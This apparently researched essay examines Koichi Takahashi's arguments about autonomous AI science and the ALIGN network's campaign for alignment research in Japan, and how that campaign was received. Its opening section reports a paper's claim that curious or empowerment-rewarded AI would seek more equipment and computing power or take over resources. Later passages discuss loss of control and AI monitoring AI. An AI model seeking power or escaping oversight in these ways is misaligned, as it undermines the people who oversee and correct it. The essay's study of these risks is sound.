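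The argument is stronger for an agent whose designers deliberately reward empowerment, which some do to encourage exploration. If two regions offer the same immediate reward, such an agent prefers the one where it can do more. Hayashi and Takahashi warn that the concern extends to an AI scientist that seeks truth purely out of curiosity. In practice, such an AI might try to obtain more laboratory equipment and computing power, according to a LessWrong post about the paper, *Universal AI Maximizes Variational Empowerment*. The paper reports no experiments and assumes unlimited computing resources, so it can't show how strong the tendency would be in a real system.

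The warning still matters for people who plan to build curiosity into machines. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) proposes turning curiosity and other aims of science into objectives that a computer can calculate. The AI's behavior would depend largely on the formula. An AI rewarded for reducing its own uncertainty might just watch the sky, while one rewarded for having a wider range of possible actions would have a direct reason to take over the observatory.

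### The RIKEN interview

Takahashi sounds much more cheerful in the RIKEN interview. Human brains evolved for everyday survival, he says, so people can understand the universe only by compressing it into theories that suit their minds. AI has different limits, and some divergence between its science and ours "may, in a sense, be inevitable". He suspects that this will be a major branching point for science. AGIS wants to view it positively, and he believes that the tension could widen the possibilities of human science.

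He also argues that people would still need a science of their own. If science is the human effort to understand the world, then removing humans may leave mathematics but not science. This argument addresses Kureha's worry about alienation more directly than anything in the autonomy paper. He leaves out competition, catastrophe and loss of control.

The difference probably comes more from the audience than from a change of mind. In the interview, he presents his own research programme to the public. His optimism is also older than his warnings. At a business event in August 2016, he was already promoting AI-driven science as a way into problems that twentieth-century science had left unsolved, such as systems that never settle into equilibrium, according to Biz/Zine's report *「人工知能の経済学」視点で考える第4次産業革命* (2016). He gives nearly the same reason in the interview. His warning about curious AI scientists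 appeared in a paper from February 2025, close to the time of the interview, and AGIS helped to fund the paper.

The two positions are also consistent, since a person can welcome a science that humans can't read and still object to using it to run hospitals. The remaining difference is that the autonomy paper explores ways to keep human and AI science compatible, while in the interview Takahashi accepts that they may diverge and doesn't ask for any safeguard.

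### No date for AGI

Searches found no dated forecast of AGI by Takahashi. Like the 2018 paper, the autonomy paper does not predict when anything will happen. Its most specific expectation is that examples of Level 3 will multiply "in the next few years". It mentions 2050 as the deadline of the Nobel Turing Challenge, in which the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano called for an AI that makes Nobel-class discoveries on its own.

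The 2030 date for general AI in Biz/Zine's report on the 2016 event comes from the reporter, not Takahashi. The reporter wrote in the introduction that general AI "is said" to be due around then, and the economist who shared the stage built his own talk on the same date. Takahashi spoke about whether the singularity, the point at which AI begins to improve beyond human control, would really come. He is recorded as saying that better computers and software alone would not bring it about, and that researchers also had to learn how living things process information. The LessWrong post about the 2025 paper also doesn't commit to a date, stating only that "some believe" AGI could arrive within a few years.

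Japanese policy analysts have been just as cautious. The strategy centre of the Japan Science and Technology Agency, CRDS (2026), mentions in slides on the education ministry's website that AI research by AI could lead to explosive progress and superintelligence. It notes that some experts expect today's models to develop into autonomous AI scientists while others think another breakthrough is needed, and it plans for both possibilities.

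Takahashi gives no dates, so readers can compare his scale with the events of 2026 only by level. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis and the year's other AI proofs don't by themselves mark a high level, because Takahashi puts theorem proving at Level 1 however hard the theorem. An AI that also chose which theorems were worth proving would rank higher. By his ratings, Sakana AI's system was already above Level 1 in 2024, though its results were much more modest. A clearer advance on his scale would be an AI that formed hypotheses in any format in a laboratory science and tested them with a robot.

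## The case for alignment research in Japan and how it was received

Takahashi made his fullest case for alignment research in Japan at the Yokohama forum in June 2024. He asked why so few people in Japan work on AI's long-term risks when the country discusses AI so much, and what ALIGN could do about it. He spent little of his half hour on whether advanced AI is dangerous, since Yoshua Bengio was due to cover catastrophic risks in the talk before his.

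### The argument of the 2024 talk

Takahashi began with Japan's existing work on AI and society. Academics had held meetings on the subject since 2014 or 2015 (his abstract and slides differ on the year), the government had published principles for "human-centric" AI in 2019, and in 2024 Japan had opened what he called the world's third AI safety institute. He objected to the focus of the discussion rather than the amount, saying that it dwelt on the harms of existing AI. He listed bias, harmful content, copyright, privacy, hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), fake news and environmental costs.

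Takahashi added that people abroad also worry about future systems with greater abilities. He supported this with material from Bengio and from the Center for AI Safety, whose founder advises ALIGN. The centre's 2023 overview sorts catastrophic risks into malicious use, races between developers or armies, accidents in careless organisations, and rogue AI. The examples on Takahashi's slide range from autonomous weapons to uncontrollable AI but include no organisational accidents, though these may be the easiest danger to explain to people who remember Fukushima.

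He then contrasted Japan, which he said had "only a minor presence" in alignment research, with the United States, Britain and Canada, where safety organisations were multiplying, many of them independent non-profits. The slides give no count of researchers. Conjecture had said much the same in 2023, but both it and ALIGN were trying to build up the field and had reason to see a gap. Some work was already under way in Japan. AI Safety 東京, a Tokyo group that holds a weekly seminar, started in January 2023, and bioshok3's introduction to AI risk followed a year later. *AI alignment language* (Tamori, Yoshizawa and Mogi, 2024), presented at the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's 2024 conference, described a programming language for specifying an AI's goals and ethics.

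### Three reasons for a Japanese effort

Takahashi called the shortage a "missed opportunity" because Japan has many researchers, is prominent in international AI governance, and is the only Asian country in the G7. He also said that global governance needs geographical and cultural diversity.

The claim about diplomacy has the best support. Yoichi Iida, an official who chaired several of the negotiations, listed Japan's contributions in his own abstract for the forum, which OIST published. Japan proposed international talks on AI principles during its G7 presidency in 2016, and Iida chaired the group that discussed the principles G20 leaders endorsed in Osaka in 2019. In 2023 Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7 agreed guiding principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI. But Japan did this with hardly any alignment researchers. The record shows that Japanese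 experts would have diplomatic talks to advise on, but it doesn't show that diplomacy has suffered without them. The G7 also excludes China, one of the two countries where developers are closest to building AGI.

The 2023 Japan AI Alignment Conference gives some idea of how many people in Japan's large research population would work on alignment, though the organisers, Conjecture and Araya, chose the guests. They got 65 people, far more than they had planned for, including 27 from Japan and 17 online, and turned several others away. Nearly all the Japanese participants who answered a survey afterwards said they knew more about alignment than before. But there were few jobs or grants to turn this interest into research, and the practical results were small. Araya hired at least one full-time alignment researcher, Conjecture was talking to two more, and some participants left unsure where to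 find funding.

Cultural diversity is harder to judge, because the slides don't explain what Japanese researchers would see that others miss. One possible answer comes from the 2023 conference, whose organisers promised Western researchers "a different set of AI safety thoughts from Japan" in Conjecture's announcement, *Japan AI Alignment Conference*. A senior RIKEN researcher, whom Conjecture doesn't name, told the meeting that people obviously could not control a superintelligence but that "living alongside one seems possible". Conjecture traced such views to Buddhist and Shinto ideas, which it thought led people to expect a superintelligence to be conscious and aligned by default.

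An unfamiliar starting point can expose assumptions that people in California take for granted, but it can also be wrong. Anyone who expects AI to turn out well by default has little reason to do the research Takahashi wants. The idea is also not only Japanese, as the Yokohama programme included a talk about living in harmony with AGI by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

The arguments from diplomacy and diversity are both about governance, and Japan could act on them by training officials and lawyers. Only the argument from the size of Japan's research population directly concerns the research ecosystem that Takahashi promised in his title.

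### Narrow and broad alignment

In the last part of the talk, Takahashi widened the meaning of alignment. He began with a narrow sense, in which today's AI should follow the collective intentions and values of its developers and users without causing harm or enabling misuse. The wording combines the British government's definition with Tan Zhi Xuan's. The slide cites a post on ALIGN's blog for Tan's definition. ALIGN had invited Tan, then a doctoral candidate at MIT, to give a webinar on how alignment should deal with people's differing values. The event page, AI Alignment Network's *#2 Tan Zhi Xuan on the pluralism in AI Alignment*, lists 22 attendees.

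He found the narrow sense inadequate because AI is evolving and "does not function in isolation". Taking both points into account results in four tasks.

| | Existing AI | Future AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI itself** | (a) Align it with developers' and users' intentions; prevent harm and misuse | (c) Control more capable and autonomous AI; align its behaviour with human values |
| **Society as a whole** | (b) A harmonious society of people and AI | (d) A harmonious society of people, AI and AGI |

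The stock market shows why society needs its own row. Kurihara's (栗原) article *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生*, written around 2021, explains how trading programs can cause a flash crash, a sudden collapse in prices. Suppose nearly all the programs sell when a price falls fast, and a few also sell when words such as "disaster" suddenly appear in many tweets. A burst of bad news triggers those few, their sales push the price down, and the fall triggers the rest. The market crashes even though every program does what its owner wanted and so could pass a test of (a). Because the owners keep their algorithms secret, nobody could have tested the programs together in advance.

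Task (d) adds AGI to such a system, which makes it similar to the 2018 ecosystem scenario. Takahashi put that paper on his map of ALIGN's projects. The map also shows that Hayashi and Yamakawa were preparing a mathematical study of part of (d), on whether and under what conditions a system of people, AI and superintelligence can reach a stable state.

"Harmonious" remains vague. An engineer can check whether a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, but the slides contain no comparable test for harmony, and people disagree about what a good society looks like. It's also unclear whether the AGIs in (d) are tools that serve the society or members whose own interests count.

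The wider scope causes a further problem for the first half of the talk. Takahashi's map of alignment research includes AI governance, the social sciences, and techniques such as watermarking and removing bias. If all of that is alignment, so is much of the Japanese work on present harms that he had just called too narrow, and Japan's presence in the field is more than minor. His complaint holds for (c) and (d), but he doesn't limit it to them.

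### How ALIGN grew

Few direct reactions to Takahashi are on record. The Yokohama programme set aside half an hour to discuss the five morning talks but doesn't record what anyone said. AI Safety 東京 later invited Hayashi to present his and Takahashi's paper on curiosity, and advertised it as part of "the latest AI safety research from Japan". Most other evidence concerns ALIGN or alignment in general.

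In June 2024, Takahashi counted about 100 active members in ALIGN's Slack workspace. A year later, Hayashi counted more than 290 community members, but that figure may include inactive members, so the two may not be comparable. Some of the audience predated ALIGN, since participants in the 2023 conference had set up a Slack channel that attracted nearly 150 people. Webinar attendance is another rough measure. Tan's webinar drew 22 people and *ALIGN Webinar #14 with Vanessa Kosoy* drew 61, though the difference could simply reflect the speaker.

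ALIGN also ran study groups on AI governance, mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and "guaranteed safe AI", which aims for mathematical assurance of how a system will behave. It announced what it called the first introductory course on alignment in Japanese, to be held in July 2024. It also organised a "Superintelligence Future Scenario Contest" with the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, on a theme close to that of Takahashi's 2018 paper. Takahashi's slides do not include the contest's date or results.

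Kadoi, a guest at the September 2024 symposium, called it "a welcome development for Japan, the world, and humanity's survival", but had started the LessWrong discussion on how to promote alignment in Japan and so was already convinced. The society's annual conference is a somewhat better test of how the case was received, because its audience is AI researchers in general. Ryota Takatsuki of ALIGN was one of four organisers of a session there on 29 May 2025, and two of the session's five talks had authors from ALIGN. Takahashi was neither an organiser nor a speaker, so ALIGN could evidently take part without him.

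ALIGN's latest expansion, the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, opened in January 2026 and owes more to Yamakawa than to Takahashi. Yamakawa chairs the chapter, which continues the work of his manifesto for humans and AIs living together. The manifesto had over 170 signatures within about a month, according to Yamakawa (2025), in *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue*. Those signatures show support for Yamakawa's proposal, so they can't count as support for Takahashi's arguments. In *Greetings on the Establishment of “Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter”* (2026), Yamakawa writes that humanity's ability to use and control AI as a mere tool is changing. Takahashi doesn't appear to be among the chapter's 13 councillors, whose fields include legal philosophy, neuroscience and education.

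### The eighteen-month target

Takahashi gave ALIGN a year and a half, until December 2025, to make "alignment/safety" a "normal part of public discussion, research, and policy consideration in Japan". AI safety was already a normal part of policy when he spoke, so taking "alignment/safety" to mean safety alone would make the objective easy to meet. A fairer test is whether Japan began to give regular attention to the long-term risks he said it neglected.

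Research moved a little in that direction. Besides the conference session, Tohoku University's *AI共生社会研究部門 [Society and AI Research Division]* lists alignment and safety research with Japanese and foreign partners among the division's tasks, though the page is undated. The government's research network still concentrated on existing AI. In September 2025, Japan AISI's *Introduction to AI safety initiatives on the J-AISI Partnership* (2025) listed 20 projects at five public research bodies and agencies. They include a dataset of false claims from social media, work on industrial standards, and a program that tries to trick a model into giving harmful answers over several turns of conversation. No project title mentions alignment or loss of control, though one RIKEN project covers the safety and governance of AI for science, which is Takahashi's field.

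On 23 December 2025, the Cabinet adopted its first national plan for AI. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) has a section on leading AI governance, but the heading of its opening chapter gives the aim of becoming "the most AI-friendly country in the world". Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported that the government also intended to double the staff of its AI safety body. Officials' priorities had changed little by July 2026, when the Cabinet Office of Japan (2026) summarised its policy in a lecture. Each of the lecture's main messages was about using AI, for instance in industry and robotics, or about the skills and data this would need.

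Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party has begun to discuss AGI. *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), published by the party, quotes Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, who told the party that an "enormous transformation" of human society was only beginning. This is a forecast and does not yet express concern about control.

Public discussion is the hardest part to assess. In *超知能のある社会*, Maruyama (丸山, 2025) spoke to engineers about a society with superintelligence, but one talk can't show what the public considers normal. On the stricter reading, ALIGN made some progress in research and little in policy. It is also unclear how much of that progress was due to ALIGN, because AI itself was advancing so fast.

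### Doubts about abstraction and Japan's importance

Several of the main objections predate Takahashi's talk, so they concern the subject rather than his version of it. In the LessWrong discussion that Kadoi started in 2023, a Tokyo lawyer suspected that abstract arguments for AI safety would never gain acceptance in Japan. Such arguments tend to conclude that a specific disaster has a very small chance of happening and must be prevented urgently. The lawyer thought Japanese people would respond better to an argument from context, which concludes that social disruption is very likely and that people should gather information. Someone else was struck that nobody they met at the 2023 conference had run a system on which lives depended, such as an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

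Takahashi's slides are open to this criticism because they name dangers but never trace one from cause to damage, whereas Kurihara does so with the flash crash. The lawyer's alternative of gathering information works only if early problems give enough warning. The hard takeoff in Takahashi's paper on scientific AI would leave little time to gather it.

Others in the discussion asked whether Japan mattered, since progress towards powerful AI seemed to come from the United States. The Japanese government accepts much of this premise. In its basic plan, it warns that Japan trails even some smaller economies in AI development and falls further behind every year, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025). Hayashi says Japan isn't even on the track in the race to AGI, which he sees as taking place in San Francisco and the Beijing–Shanghai area.

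He still sees a role for Japan. OpenAI invited outside researchers to test its o3 model before release, and it drew the safety risks it considered from research by outside bodies such as METR, Apollo Research and the British government's institute. Studying a model's risks takes largely different skills from making the model bigger. Hayashi expects researchers who can't help to build AGI to move into safety and the automation of research, and Takahashi works in both.

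This reply's weak point is that outside testers need a company to give them access. Hayashi also warns that alignment is never free of politics and that American and Chinese interests may come first. That risk gives Japan a more direct reason to take part than any of Takahashi's three, because a country that imports its AI will have to live with the values other people built into it.

Another doubt is about timing. In undated material from a working group on AI investment, the Cabinet Office of Japan recorded the opinion that models will not soon reach anything like AGI and that their recent very rapid improvement will not continue. On that view, Japan can leave tasks (c) and (d) for later. But alignment research takes time, so the opinion supports waiting only if the experts who hold it can be confident that they would notice early if they were wrong.

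### Culture as an obstacle and an advantage

Yamakawa suggests that Japan is passive about existential risk partly because polytheism and friendly robots in anime lead people to expect AI to be a partner and to underestimate the danger. He also suggests that *sontaku*, the habit of guessing what superiors want and complying before they ask, discourages people from raising an alarm, and that regulators who pride themselves on flexibility put off distant problems. He adds that many Japanese people don't realise how fast AI is improving, find it hard to believe so large a danger is real, and have trouble following a debate that takes place mostly in English.

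These explanations are plausible but untested, and they call for different remedies. A course in Japanese would help with the language barrier but not with *sontaku*. The point about polytheism is also in tension with Takahashi's argument from diversity, because the outlook that might make a Japanese contribution distinctive could also keep people from seeing a need for one.

Supporters of Yamakawa's manifesto see the same culture as a strength. At a meeting in July 2025, the AI researcher Hitoshi Matsubara said he had signed almost by reflex, which he attributed to growing up with *Astro Boy*, Osamu Tezuka's comic about a robot hero. The speakers also discussed why more people had not signed, and *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, from the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, gives four explanations: fear that AI will improve too fast for coexistence, a Christian belief that humans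 should rule the world, jobs at companies that officially call AI a tool, and an instinctive dread of a superior intelligence. Only the explanation about speed addresses the objectors' reasons. Whatever people believed about robots, an AI that overtook them within days might never need their cooperation.

### Kurihara on the fear of AI

The most developed Japanese alternative comes from Satoshi Kurihara. He was president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence in 2024, co-organised the Yokohama forum and was due to speak there on the same morning as Takahashi. His article on AI threat theories came out some years before Takahashi's talk, so it wasn't a response to the talk. Kurihara attributes much of the fear to films and appearances. A robot vacuum cleaner only follows rules, but people watch it move, imagine that it has a mind, and then imagine it hurting them. He wrote that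 the AI of the time was a tool and an extension of the pocket calculator.

He also found it odd to treat control as a special problem of AI, when no engineer understands an entire operating system. But an operating system doesn't choose its own goals. Kurihara concedes that AI with goals of its own would be harder to control, and that developers must prevent it from rewriting those goals. To deal with growing complexity, he proposes having AI monitor AI, which he admits will leave people less and less room to intervene. Takahashi would see this loss of human oversight as part of the danger.

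By 2026 Kurihara was more worried, mainly about how AI affects its users. In *AI による人の変容と安全保障についての考察* (栗原, 2026), he expects a small minority to use AI well while most people come to depend on it. He cites Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to list probable militants. At first, he writes, staff checked every name. As the lists grew and seemed accurate enough, they began to skip the check, which may have led to more civilian deaths. Nobody forced the staff to rely on the system, and it didn't need to be more intelligent than they were. Takahashi's ecosystem scenario depends on the same kind of reliance, and Lavender is a more concrete example of it than any in his Yokohama slides.
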